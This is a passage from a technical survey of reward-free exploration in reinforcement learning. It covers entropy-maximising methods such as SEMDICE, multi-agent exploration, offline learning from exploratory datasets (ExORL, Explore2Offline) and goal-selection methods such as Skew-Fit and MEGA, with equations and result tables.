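In a single episode, the policy with the best average visits was barely better than random actions. The test covers only short-term exploration, though, because the discount factor of 0.9 puts 90% of the weight on the first 22 of each episode's 200 steps. The method also needs a simulator, and its table of counts becomes impractical when there are many states and actions.

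Santos and colleagues also give a simpler hardness proof. At each state, their agent decides whether to include a number in a sum, and the objective is zero only if the included numbers add up to a target. Finding the best policy then solves the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Their objective is a squared error, so the proof shows that smooth, convex objectives can be hard to optimize, but the earlier proof is still needed for entropy.

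Some work on agents built on language models also aims for even visits within one episode. These agents usually have the earlier turns of an episode in their input, so they have the memory that a Markovian policy lacks. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises an agent each time it receives an observation it has already had in the same episode. For episodes of a fixed length, minimising this penalty is the same as maximising the number of distinct observations. Fewer repeats allow a higher entropy but do not guarantee one. For example, the sequences ABAB and AAAB both contain two repeats, but their entropies are 1 bit and 0.81 bits.

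### Why an even replay buffer can come from an uneven policy

APT, RE3 and ProtoRL compare each state with a replay buffer that many past policies have filled. Their reward evens out the visits in the buffer, but the current policy only has to visit the states that earlier policies rarely visited.

For example, suppose the buffer holds 60 visits to the left room and 40 to the right. With a reward of −log₂ of each room's share, the left room is worth 0.74 bits and the right room 1.32 bits, so the best response is to go right every time. After 20 more visits the buffer is even, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the policy's own visits have an entropy of 0 because they were all to the right room. If it keeps going right, the left room becomes the rarer one, and the policy has to switch.

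More data does not solve this. Once the buffer contains 5,000 visits to each room, another 20 visits to one room lower the buffer's entropy by about three millionths of a bit. The rewards for the two rooms are then almost equal, so the policy gets almost as much reward for staying in one room as for visiting both.

The buffer plays the same role as the mixture of policies in MaxEnt, which visits states evenly although the individual policies may not. Someone who wants only the data can ignore any unevenness in the individual policies. It matters if the researcher discards the buffer and keeps the last policy, as is usual before fine-tuning.

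MEPOL estimates the entropy from the current policy's visits alone, so the agent has to keep gathering new episodes as the policy changes. EVE, the eigenvector method of Adamczyk and colleagues, avoids this but needs the transition probabilities.

### SEMDICE: one even policy from old data

Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, learn a single policy with high state entropy from stored transitions, whichever policies collected them. Their method searches over state–action distributions, where entropy is concave, and not over policies. Let d_D be the distribution of pairs in the stored data. SEMDICE chooses d to maximise

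−Σ d(s) log d(s) − α Σ d_D(s,a) f(d(s,a)/d_D(s,a)).

The first sum is the state entropy of the new policy. The second penalizes moving away from the data, where f is a convex function and α sets the penalty's weight. Two sets of linear constraints apply. The flow condition from the convex problem described earlier ensures that some policy can produce d, and the other set requires d(s) to equal the sum of d(s,a) over actions.

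To avoid needing the transition probabilities, the derivation moves to the dual problem, which has an unknown number for each constraint:

1. Give each state a number ν(s) for its flow condition and a number μ(s) for the condition that links d(s) to d(s,a).
2. Collect everything that multiplies d(s,a) into one quantity, e(s,a) = μ(s) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s), where s′ is the next state.
3. Solve for d(s) with ν and μ held fixed. The answer is d(s) = exp(−μ(s) − 1), so at the optimum μ(s) equals −log d(s) − 1.
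4. Solve for the ratio w(s,a) = d(s,a)/d_D(s,a) in the same way. It depends only on e(s,a)/α.

Step 3 shows how SEMDICE differs from a buffer-based reward. Apart from a constant, μ(s) is the reward −log d(s), but d is the distribution of the policy being computed, not the buffer's. The number ν(s) acts like the value of a state under this reward, and e(s,a) measures how much better or worse an action is than that value.

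Substituting the two solutions leaves one function to minimise over ν and μ:

(1 − γ) E[ν(s₀)] + α E_D[f\*(e(s,a)/α)] + Σ exp(−μ(s) − 1).

Here s₀ is the starting state, E_D is the average over stored pairs, and f\*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) for x ≥ 0. The function is convex and has no constraints, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Treating d(s) and d(s,a) as separate variables makes this possible. With d(s,a) alone, the entropy would contain the logarithm of a sum over actions, and step 4 would have no such simple solution.

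The policy then takes action a in state s with probability proportional to the ratio w(s,a) times d_D(s,a). In the experiments, w depends on x = e(s,a)/α and equals x + 1 if x is positive and exp(x) otherwise. A pair with x = 1 should therefore occur twice as often as in the data, one with x = 0 equally often, and one with x = −1 about 0.37 times as often.

For larger problems, neural networks represent ν and μ, and the algorithm makes three changes. It replaces the sum of exponentials, which can cause exploding gradients, with its logarithm. This shifts the solution by a constant but leaves w the same. It then estimates the sum from stored states, which requires their density, and densities are hard to estimate in continuous spaces. Finally, it replaces the average over next states with the one next state recorded in the data, which is exact if transitions are deterministic but biased if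 they are random.

The method can learn from any earlier data, but it cannot give visits to a pair that never occurs in them, whatever finite value the ratio w takes. In practice, the agent keeps adding its own episodes to the buffer. The exact solution also maximises entropy minus the penalty for departing from the data, not entropy alone.

### Policy entropy against buffer entropy

Lee, Sun and Abbeel measured both entropies in 100 randomly generated environments with 20 states and 4 actions. Each algorithm gathered ten episodes at a time, added them to the buffer and updated its policy, until the buffer held 1,000 episodes. Three baselines used a changing intrinsic reward computed from all past visits: 1/√N(s,a), 1/√N(s) or −log d_D(s), where N is the number of visits. The last is the tabular equivalent of APT and ProtoRL.

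The reward −log d_D(s) brought the buffer close to its maximum entropy, but the policy's own entropy did not converge to the maximum. Only SEMDICE converged to a policy with the highest state entropy. It also evened out the buffer in fewer episodes than the −log d_D(s) baseline, so focusing on a single policy did not make the data less even in this test. In another test, SEMDICE still found the best policy when all the data came from random actions.

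The researchers also tried a policy-gradient method that used only the current policy's visits. With a carefully chosen learning rate, it reached nearly the same entropy as SEMDICE but needed 100 times as many samples.

The results were similar in MountainCar, which has a continuous state space. The researchers saved each policy after 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps, ran it for 30,000 steps and counted its visits on a 51 × 51 grid. SEMDICE covered more of the space at each stage, whereas the policies of APT, ProtoRL and MEPOL kept shifting between regions. Lee, Sun and Abbeel suspect that a changing, learned reward caused the shifting. That could explain APT and ProtoRL but not MEPOL, which has no intrinsic reward. MEPOL may have needed more steps.

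They then measured state entropy on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which includes two simulated walking bodies and a robot arm. SEMDICE reached the highest entropy with the two-legged walker and the arm. With the four-legged body, it also came first according to the paper's text, but only close to the maximum according to the caption of the results figure. Several other methods reached a similar entropy with the walker, but they took almost 2 million steps, while SEMDICE learned a suitable policy within 100,000. Entropy was measured with a nearest-neighbour estimate, which is closer to the objective that APT and ProtoRL maximise than to SEMDICE's, so it is unlikely to have favoured SEMDICE.

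### Rewarding a varied future

An even state distribution can also come from an agent that stays in one part of the environment for a whole run. Suppose an agent picks one of the two rooms at random when it starts and then stays there. Its visits are even when averaged over many runs, but once it has entered a room, it never visits the other one in that run.

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026), in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, reward the agent at every step for the variety of what comes next. For each state s and action a, they define the distribution of future states as

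d(s′|s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ⁻¹ pₖ(s′|s,a), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

where pₖ(s′|s,a) is the probability of being in s′ after k steps. The intrinsic reward is the entropy of this distribution, or more generally its negative KL divergence from a chosen target. The user can also apply it to selected features, such as the agent's position, and can include future actions.

The agent that stays in its first room gets almost no reward, while one that keeps moving between the rooms gets nearly 1 bit per step. But an agent that tosses a coin before each visit also gets nearly 1 bit, because the reward averages over all possible futures. This objective therefore lies between the two earlier ones. It depends on where the agent is now but not on where it has been, so it doesn't require memory.

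A lower bound connects the new reward to the usual objective. Let d̃ be the average of the future distributions over all the state–action pairs the agent visits. With a uniform target, the bound is

E[H(d(·|s,a))] ≤ H(d) + L √(2 KL(d‖d̃)),

where L is a constant and d is now the policy's overall distribution over state–action pairs. If d̃ equals d, the square root disappears, and the average entropy of the futures cannot exceed the entropy of all visits together, just as with single episodes. Raising the new objective then also raises a guaranteed minimum for the old one.

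d̃ generally differs from d because it counts future visits from states the agent has already taken time to reach. With γ = 0.99, the average visit counted in d comes at step 99, and in d̃ at step 199. The difference disappears if the starting states already follow the agent's long-run distribution, or as γ approaches 1. Otherwise the square root remains, and a high value of the new objective is a weaker guarantee of overall coverage.

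The second reason for choosing this reward is that an agent can learn it from old transitions. The future from one state consists of the next state and the future from there:

d(·|s,a) = E[(1 − γ) · (next state) + γ · d(·|s′,a′)],

where s′ is now the next state and a′ the next action. Value functions obey the same kind of rule. Applying the rule repeatedly shrinks any error by a factor of at least γ each time, so a neural network can learn the distribution from single transitions without following whole episodes. In practice, Bolland and colleagues use several steps at once and leave out a correction for differences between old and new policies, so the estimate partly depends on the old ones. Learning became unstable when γ was close to 1, and an action-entropy bonus was critical for keeping it stable.

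The experiments used grid mazes from the Minigrid suite and measured how evenly the agent visited positions. The baselines were soft actor-critic, which rewards only random actions, and a version of it that rewarded positions with a low overall probability. In the mazes harder to explore, the second baseline visited positions most evenly overall. The agent trained with the new reward came close and learned much faster, probably because it can reuse old transitions.

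Bolland and colleagues report that the new reward often gave more even visits within individual episodes. However, their measure averages the visits of all episodes that begin in the same place before computing the entropy, rather than computing it for each episode separately. If the agent always starts in the same place, this measure is identical to the overall one, and the two methods often scored nearly the same in such mazes. With a task reward added, all the methods performed similarly at their best settings.

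### Spreading the work over several agents

When many copies of a simulator run in parallel, one policy no longer has to cover everything. For m agents whose pooled visits have distribution d, the formula for single episodes applies again, with agents in place of episodes:

H(d) = (1/m) Σ H(dᵢ) + (1/m) Σ KL(dᵢ‖d).

The first term is the average entropy of the individual agents, and the second measures how much they differ. A large second term is a sign of patchy exploration within one policy's episodes, but it is useful in a team. It reaches its maximum, log m for m agents, when no two agents visit the same state. If two agents each stay in their own room, each agent's visits have zero entropy, but their pooled visits have 1 bit in every round, without memory or coin tosses.

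In *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents*, De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) train such a team to maximise the expected entropy of the visits it collects when every agent runs one episode. Each agent has its own policy and its own copy of the environment, so the agents don't interact. After each round, the algorithm computes the entropy of all the visits together and makes every agent's actions more likely in proportion to that entropy.

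They also argue that specialised agents produce more predictable data. They prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed for the sample's entropy to be close to the true distribution's. This bound is smaller when the true entropy is low, so agents that each cover a small area should need fewer samples. However, the proof assumes independent samples, and successive states in an episode are not independent.

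The experiments used two grid worlds with 43 states, one with two rooms joined by a corridor and the other with a maze, both with and without random errors in movement. Over five runs, teams of two or six agents reached higher entropy and visited more distinct states than a single policy trained on the same number of episodes. The teams' datasets varied very little between runs, because each agent followed almost the same path every time. We would expect this from the two-room example, where the specialists never have to randomise.

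*K-Myriad* extends the idea to continuous states and many more simulators. Its policies share the first layers of a neural network, and each has its own small output network, called a head. After each round of episodes, the algorithm pools all visited states and applies the nearest-neighbour estimator to them. A state's nearest neighbour may come from another policy's episode, so a policy gains little by going where the others have been.

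The researchers trained 1, 10 or 50 policies on 1,000 copies of a simulated ant. The total number of episodes was fixed, so a single policy learned from all 1,000 copies, while each of 50 policies had only about 20. On open ground, the single policy reached the highest entropy, ten policies came close, and fifty learned more slowly. In environments with stairs and uneven terrain, the 50 policies reached higher entropy than the single policy, with fewer samples. In another test, giving ten policies more episodes raised their entropy and coverage. These results come from four runs per setting and suggest that dividing the work among policies helps when the environment is difficult enough for the benefit to outweigh each policy's smaller share of data.

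The policies did become different from one another, as the average KL divergence between the states visited by one policy and those visited by the others shows:

| Number of policies | Open ground | Maze | Pyramids (stairs) | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 1.33 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 1.04 |

Even so, the policies were far from covering separate parts of the space. The difference term in the formula above cannot exceed these averages, so it was at most about 1.3 nats for 50 policies. It would be ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats if the policies did not overlap at all.

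A varied team also offers a choice of starting points for a later task. *K-Myriad* tested all 50 policies on each new goal and continued training only the most successful. That policy learned faster at first than a single pre-trained explorer, but the two ended with similar success rates. Choosing the best policy also takes extra episodes with the task's reward, which a single explorer does not need.

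## Do datasets gathered this way train good policies offline?

A researcher who needs only data can keep the replay buffer and discard the exploring policies. The most thorough test of such data is ExORL (exploratory data for offline reinforcement learning), from *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022). The paper found that exploratory data can train good policies for several tasks at once. But data from entropy-maximising explorers were not consistently better than data from other explorers, and on one task they were worse than data from random actions.

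### Collect, relabel, learn

In ExORL, an explorer collects transitions without a reward, a program relabels each transition by computing its reward r(s,a) for a given task, and an offline algorithm learns a policy from the relabelled data. Running the policy in the environment then gives its score. In a maze with four goals, for example, one dataset gives four relabelled copies and four policies.

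Relabelling assumes that the reward can be computed from the stored states and actions. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* argues that in many tasks with rare rewards, success can be observed only when the agent reaches its goal. In those tasks, the stored transitions cannot be relabelled, and only the pre-trained policy is useful.

### Why offline learners err on actions the data lack

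Most offline algorithms estimate Q(s,a), the expected discounted reward. Each update moves this estimate towards

r(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. The data show the results of only some of these actions, and for the others the network has to guess.

Suppose the data contain one action in s′, with a true value of 5. The network estimates 8 for another action, which would make the robot fall and earn nothing. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the estimate for the previous step moves towards 7.92 instead of 4.95, and later updates pass the error further back. An online agent would soon try the action, fall and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't test the action this way.

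This can happen even when the guesses are not too high on average. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the guesses have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest guess is about 1.5 on average.

Offline algorithms usually handle this problem by staying close to the recorded actions. The simplest, behaviour cloning (BC), copies them and ignores the reward. Critic-regularised regression (CRR) copies only those that seem better than average. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. TD3+BC takes TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. TD3 alone has no such protection because it was designed for online use.

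Broader data address the cause of the same problem. If the dataset includes the fall, the network learns that the action is worth 0. Collecting such data requires a variety of actions, which maximizing state entropy alone may not provide, as the five-state chain showed.

### Nine explorers and five learners

ExORL used simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks, and gave the agents the simulator's state variables instead of images. It compared nine ways of collecting data:

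| What the explorer's reward favours | Methods |
|---|---|
| Outcomes that its models predict badly or disagree about | ICM, RND, Disagreement |
| Even coverage of states | APT, ProtoRL |
| A set of distinct skills | DIAYN, SMM, APS |
| No reward, uniformly random actions | Random |

APT and ProtoRL, the nearest-neighbour methods described earlier, target state entropy most directly. SMM also aims for a broad state distribution, but Yarats and colleagues class it with the skill methods because their version learns four skills.

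Each explorer usually gathered 1 million transitions (1,000 episodes). Five learners (BC, CRR, CQL, TD3+BC and TD3) each trained for 500,000 updates. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

On three tasks (swinging up a pole, running with a simulated cheetah and reaching with a Jaco robot arm), plain TD3 usually beat the algorithms designed for offline use. Yarats and colleagues suggest that varied data require less extrapolation and make it easier to combine parts of different episodes. The comparison may somewhat favour TD3, though, because the researchers tuned the offline algorithms on data from an agent trained to make the cheetah run, and the level of caution that works best on such data may be too high for exploratory data.

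A single exploratory dataset for Walker, a two-legged body, was enough to nearly solve standing and walking, but running remained further from optimal. The researchers then compared ProtoRL's data with the replay buffer of a TD3 agent that had trained to stand. Over four tasks (standing, walking, running and flipping), policies trained on the ProtoRL data scored 106% higher on average. The TD3 buffer was good for learning to stand but transferred poorly to other tasks. This choice of baseline favours exploration, since an agent training to stand gets little reward for the movements that running or flipping requires.

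TD3+BC performed best on the task-specific buffer, where staying close to the recorded actions is sensible, while TD3 performed best on exploratory data.

Mixing the two kinds of data worked well. With the total fixed at 1 million transitions, TD3 scored nearly as high on new tasks when 25% of the data came from ProtoRL as when all of it did. A small share of ProtoRL data also let TD3 match TD3+BC on the original task. Adding ProtoRL's intrinsic reward to the task reward during collection was less reliable. It helped an agent trained to stand gather data for walking, but data from a cheetah trained to run forwards was still not enough for learning to run backwards.

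Returns on Walker's walking and running tasks also rose for all nine explorers as the dataset grew from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, though on running they began to level off before reaching the optimum. When the researchers trained only on later parts of ICM's buffer, they found that the early transitions mattered too, so the whole history of exploration was useful, not just the data from the last policies.

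### How much of the benefit comes from state entropy?

On the Jaco arm, random actions gave better data than every exploration method, including APT and ProtoRL. Yarats and colleagues explain that the explorers moved the arm outside its workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting position. Maximising state entropy leads an explorer to visit positions outside the workspace because they are as new as any others, and there are a great many of them because the arm has 55 state variables.

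At large budgets on Walker, the best data came from ICM, which rewards prediction errors. At small budgets, it came from DIAYN, a skill-discovery method. On the cheetah's running task, no dataset brought the learners close to the optimal policy. The researchers think the explorers gathered too little data in the fast-moving states where the reward is high.

The 106% result comes from comparing ProtoRL's data with data gathered for a different task, so it shows the value of exploration in general but cannot show that state entropy is a better objective than prediction error. On Walker, where the study compared explorers directly, ICM, ProtoRL and APS gave similar results, all much better than random actions. The study did not test whether datasets with higher entropy led to higher returns.

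Researchers using the ExORL datasets have often chosen the data gathered by RND, which explores using prediction error. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the release as covering six simulated domains and 19 tasks, with up to 10 million steps from each explorer. For zero-shot methods, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chose RND data as the highest of three quality levels, followed by DIAYN and then random actions. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also train on RND data. These choices may partly be convention, but they mean that much of the later evidence from ExORL's data has little bearing on state entropy.

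### Explore2Offline

In a similar study that appeared at the same time, *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) also collected data without a reward, relabelled them and trained policies offline, which they called Explore2Offline. Four of their explorers followed curiosity rewards based on prediction errors or on disagreement between models, two used a learned model to plan towards states with a high curiosity reward, and one acted at random. None of the seven maximised state entropy. For comparison, the researchers also collected data with an agent that knew the task.

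The experiments covered 14 tasks with four bodies: a cup that catches a ball on a string, a finger that turns an object, a two-jointed arm and Walker. Half of the tasks were harder variants with restricted starting or target positions, and some of these had rarer rewards. CRR was the only offline learner, with three seeds per dataset and up to 5 million transitions.

On most tasks outside Walker, policies trained on the best exploratory data scored nearly as high as those trained on the task-aware agent's data. In the harder ball-catching task, policies scored 0 with random data, 965 with the best exploratory data and 975 with the task-aware agent's data. On Walker's standard walking task, the scores were 147, 456 and 980, in the same order.

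Averaged over all tasks, however, random actions came close to the curiosity methods, and no exploration method was best everywhere. With fewer than about 100,000 transitions, even knowing the task in advance helped little. The size of an exploratory dataset predicted the final score much better than the amount of reward it contained. In the transfer tests, exploratory data sometimes worked where data gathered for a slightly different goal failed. This advantage was visible with the finger and a simple point mass, but less clear with the arm, the cheetah and Walker.

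Both studies support collecting more data and reusing them for several tasks. Their results differ on Walker, which Lambert and colleagues could not solve even with five times as many transitions as ExORL usually used. Their walking policy scored only 60 with ICM's data, although ICM was among the best explorers for Walker in ExORL. The learner may explain part of the gap, since ExORL found CRR weaker than TD3 on exploratory data. The explorers also used different underlying algorithms, so the two ICM datasets may have been quite different. Lambert and colleagues say that their results do not separate the effect of data quality from the limits of CRR.

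### Later tests of entropy-based data

Suttle, Suresh and Nieto-Granda (2025), in *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the choice of entropy more directly. They kept APT's learning algorithm and changed its reward to suit Shannon entropy, Rényi entropy or behavioural entropy. The last of these replaces each probability p with

w(p) = exp(−β(−log p)^α)

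before computing the Shannon formula. With α = β = 1, it is ordinary Shannon entropy. With 100 states, α = 0.5 and the matching β of about 2.15, a state with probability 0.001 counts as if it had probability 0.0036, and one with probability 0.1 as if it had 0.039. A low α therefore gives rare states more weight.

The datasets had 500,000 transitions, and the offline learners were TD3, CQL and CRR. The table shows the best score for each kind of data:

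| Task | Shannon | Rényi | Behavioural | RND | SMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 955 | 989 | 990 | 948 | 496 |
| Walker, walk | 896 | 878 | 905 | 736 | 409 |
| Walker, run | 361 | 441 | 385 | 341 | 140 |
| Quadruped, walk | 756 | 777 | 845 | 699 | 425 |
| Quadruped, run | 490 | 491 | 522 | 491 | 275 |

Data gathered by maximizing Shannon entropy beat RND data on four tasks and equalled it on the fifth, which is better evidence for maximizing state entropy than ExORL provides. SMM's low scores show that a broad target distribution is not enough if the algorithm matches it poorly.

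The ranking of the three entropies is less certain. Each score is the best result across all datasets, learners and seeds, but the number of datasets differed. For each body there were eight behavioural datasets, five Rényi, two Shannon, and one each for RND and SMM. An objective with more datasets tends to get a higher maximum score even if the objectives are equally good.

The same experiments qualify ExORL's finding that more data helps. With 3 million transitions gathered by maximizing Shannon entropy instead of 500,000, scores rose on Walker's standing and running tasks but fell on both Quadruped tasks. The drop may have occurred because Suttle and colleagues trained for only 100,000 updates, so each transition in the larger dataset was used about a sixth as often.

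*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* reports much worse results for APT. Its authors trained CQL and DDPG, a simpler predecessor of TD3, on data from grid worlds with rooms joined by narrow corridors. They compared existing explorers with their own, ROVER, which maximises a kernel-based form of Rényi entropy. Each step costs one point, so a score of −300 means that the agent never reached the goal. In a world with five rooms, the average scores over seven seeds were:

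| Source of the data | CQL, goal in room 4 | CQL, goal in room 5 | DDPG, goal in room 4 | DDPG, goal in room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT, SMM, RND or random actions | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| CIC (a skill method) | −21 | −300 | −101 | −143 |
| ROVER | −21 | −26 | −141 | −222 |

In a smaller world with two rooms, CQL sometimes reached the second room when trained on random data, but never on data from APT, SMM or RND.

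CIC and ROVER covered similar areas, but CIC spread its visits more evenly, while ROVER concentrated them near the start and along the corridors. The researchers suggest that DDPG needs even coverage because it becomes unstable where data are sparse, whereas CQL benefits from many examples of complete routes to the goal. If they are right, the best dataset depends on the learner and is not always the most even one. CQL's success in room 5 also shows that plain off-policy learners don't always perform best on exploratory data. However, the researchers designed these worlds to expose unstable exploration, so APT's failures may not carry over to other environments.

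Splitting exploration among several agents can also improve the data. De Paola and colleagues relabelled their grid-world datasets for each possible goal and ran offline Q-learning on each relabelled copy. Data from a team trained to maximise its joint entropy gave the best results for far more goals than data from a single entropy-maximising agent or from random actions.

In other recent work too, the learner has to suit the data. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or not?*, note that behaviour cloning can be enough for expert data, while mixed or poor data usually need methods that combine parts of different trajectories. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), model-free methods did best with plentiful, high-quality data, while planning with a learned model needed less data and generalised better from suboptimal data.

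### Images and manipulation

The ExORL paper named image observations and manipulation as the next challenges. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) included both in a study of 31 tasks. It used DreamerV3, which learns a world model (a network that predicts what happens next) and trains its policy on imagined episodes. One agent learned online, and a second then learned offline from the first agent's complete replay buffer. The second agent usually did worse despite having the same data, because its policy exploited errors in the world model and could not discover them by acting. In a maze, the cells on the online agent's route had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 for the offline agent's route.

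Exploratory data reduced this problem. The explorer in these tests sought transitions on which several models disagreed, not high state entropy. Offline agents trained on its data generally did better than the agent that collected it, and on some tasks they matched an online agent trained on the task itself. But purely exploratory data gave much lower scores than task-specific data on two hard tasks: making a four-legged body run using camera images, and picking up and placing an object. On the running task, collecting data with an equal mixture of task and exploration rewards worked better than using either alone, but this requires knowing the task before collection starts.

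Letting the offline agent gather a little data of its own also helped. Chen and colleagues allowed this only after the world model's errors became unusually large. The extra data averaged less than 6% of the original dataset and largely closed the gap to the online agent.

For robots that navigate by camera, the kind of random movement used to gather data matters. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) compared datasets from several types of action noise in simulation. With "pink" noise, successive actions are correlated, so the robot travels further than it would with independent random actions. One hour of data from uniformly distributed pink noise gave about the same success rate as three hours from Gaussian pink noise. A well-chosen random explorer is therefore a stronger baseline than the independent random actions used in most of these comparisons.

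Recent work in manipulation restricts or directs exploration, which fits ExORL's result on the Jaco arm. *Learning Where it Matters* (2026) collects data for tasks such as insertion by keeping the robot's hand inside a small sphere around the point of contact, so the robot explores this region densely instead of covering its whole workspace.

Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, argue that covering many states and actions is not enough if the data don't show how to get from one state to another. They had one person disturb a scene while another kept working on the task by remote control, then trained a robot policy to imitate the recordings. In simulated grocery packing, the success rate was 69.7%, compared with 54.7% after training on standard demonstrations.

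Both datasets showed a cracker box in the same four places, but the standard demonstrations contained three different moves between those places and the new data contained seven. A count of the places visited would be the same for both datasets, so the result suggests measuring the variety of transitions as well as states. It does not directly test reward-free exploration, because people collected the data and the policy learned by imitation.

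## How is it used to learn goal-reaching and to serve rewards named later?

In ExORL, every new task needs its own round of offline training. An agent can avoid this by learning many behaviours while it explores. A goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g) takes a desired state g as an extra input and is trained to reach it. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to produce a policy for any reward function without further training, and both approaches depend on good exploration.

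### Why familiar goals keep an agent near its start

A policy trained only to maximise state entropy can do nothing else: a user has no way of telling it to go to a particular door and stop there. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, therefore maximise the mutual information between the goal G of an episode and the state S in which the episode ends:

I(S;G) = H(S) − H(S|G) = H(G) − H(G|S).

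In the first form, the agent should end its episodes in many different states, with the goal determining which one. In the second, the agent should set itself varied goals, which makes H(G) high, and reach them so reliably that the goal can be inferred from the final state, which makes H(G|S) low. The second form is easier to optimise because ordinary goal-conditioned training lowers H(G|S), which leaves only the choice of goals.

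That training usually relies on hindsight experience replay (HER). If a robot aims for the kitchen but ends up in the hall, the algorithm relabels the episode as if the hall had been the goal. The agent therefore learns from every episode, but only how to reach places it has already been. The chance of reaching a distant goal through random actions falls exponentially with the number of steps needed.

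Drawing goals from the replay buffer ensures that they are possible, which matters when the agent sees through a camera, since most arrays of pixels are not images of any real scene. But most stored states lie near the start, so most goals do too, and the new episodes add still more states there. Pong and colleagues showed this in a four-room world with a policy that reached its goals almost perfectly. When they drew goals in proportion to past visits, the agent still stayed mostly near its start because of how the goals were chosen.

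### Skew-Fit: giving rare states more weight

Skew-Fit corrects the choice by repeating three steps:

1. Draw goals from a generative model of states, pursue them and record the states visited.
2. Use the model to estimate the density q(s) of each recorded state, and give the state a weight of q(s)^α, where α is negative.
3. Resample the recorded states in proportion to their weights and fit a new model to the result.

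Suppose a robot has spent 90% of its time in the hall, 9% in the kitchen and 1% in the cellar. If the model is exact and the robot reaches every goal, the shares change as follows:

| Place | Past visits | One round, α = −0.5 | Two rounds, α = −0.5 | One round, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Kitchen | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Cellar | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
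| Entropy (bits) | 0.52 | 1.12 | 1.44 | 1.58 |

Each round raises the shares to the power 1 + α and rescales them to add up to one. After t rounds the exponent is (1 + α)ᵗ. If −1 ≤ α < 0, this exponent shrinks towards zero, and because any positive number to the power zero is 1, the goals become uniform.

Real models are not exact, but Pong and colleagues prove that a round still raises the entropy if the model's log-densities correlate positively with the true ones and α is close enough to zero. An α near −1 works faster but relies more on the estimates for rare states, where a small error in q changes the weight greatly.

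Skew-Fit can only reweight states the agent has already visited. Its convergence proof assumes that the agent always has some chance of reaching every state, for instance through random actions, and that the states it reaches are at least as varied as its goals. The agent therefore first reaches new states by chance, and Skew-Fit then makes it return to them often.

In six runs with a simulated ant in a labyrinth, Skew-Fit was the only method tested that made significant progress. The baselines included HER, a count-based bonus and a method that picks goals by difficulty. In a simulated lifting task learned from images, the Skew-Fit agent practised lifting more often once it had seen the object in the air a few times. The other methods' agents hardly increased their rate of lifting after the first 100,000 steps.

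Pong and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to open a door from camera images, without a task reward. With Skew-Fit, the arm opened the door occasionally after three hours and reached a 95% success rate after about five and a half. With RIG, the same learning method without the reweighting, it began to open the door only after five hours. The comparison used one agent per method, and the researchers judged success by eye.

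### MEGA: going to the rarest goal

Even when goals are sampled uniformly from the explored area, that area may grow slowly. If an agent has explored a disc with a radius of ten metres, the outermost metre contains only 19% of the area, so about four in five goals lie further inside. In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) instead send the agent to the goals it has achieved least often, a method they call MEGA.

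Pitis and colleagues argue that, since the algorithm can relabel any episode with any goal, only the contents of the replay buffer matter, whichever goals the agent was pursuing. Ideally the buffer would cover the goals a user will later ask for, but at first it may contain none of them, in which case the KL divergence from the desired goals to the achieved ones is infinite. The agent does not know in which direction the desired goals lie, so it should expand in all directions. They formalise this as maximising the entropy of all goals achieved so far.

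Let p be the distribution of achieved goals in the buffer, and let q be the distribution of goals the agent would achieve if it pursued a candidate goal ĝ. When the buffer is large, the candidate that raises the entropy fastest is the one with the highest value of

KL(q‖p) + H(q) = −Σ q(g) log p(g).

The right-hand side is the average of the reward −log d from MaxEnt, applied to goals. If the agent always reaches ĝ, this average reduces to −log p(ĝ), so the best choice is the achieved goal with the lowest density. Repeated visits raise that density until another goal becomes the rarest, which gradually makes the distribution of achieved goals in the buffer more uniform.

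At the start of each episode, MEGA does the following:

1. Draw 100 candidate goals from the buffer.
2. Discard those the agent is unlikely to reach, according to its own value estimates. The cutoff depends on how often it has recently succeeded.
3. Pursue the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated density.
4. After reaching it, act more randomly to explore the surroundings.

In the three-room example, 100 draws include the cellar 63% of the time, and MEGA then goes there if it can. Skew-Fit with α = −1 would go there a third of the time.

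Pitis and colleagues compared goal-selection rules on two mazes and two robot-arm tasks, with three runs each. In the point maze, the MEGA agent reached the far corner within about 2,000 episodes. An agent that drew goals nearly uniformly from those achieved, as Skew-Fit does, did not solve the maze within a million steps, and neither did the other baselines. The best earlier published method needed about 7.5 million steps, roughly 100 times as many as MEGA, though its different learning algorithm may explain some of that gap. In the ant maze, choosing goals of intermediate difficulty also worked.

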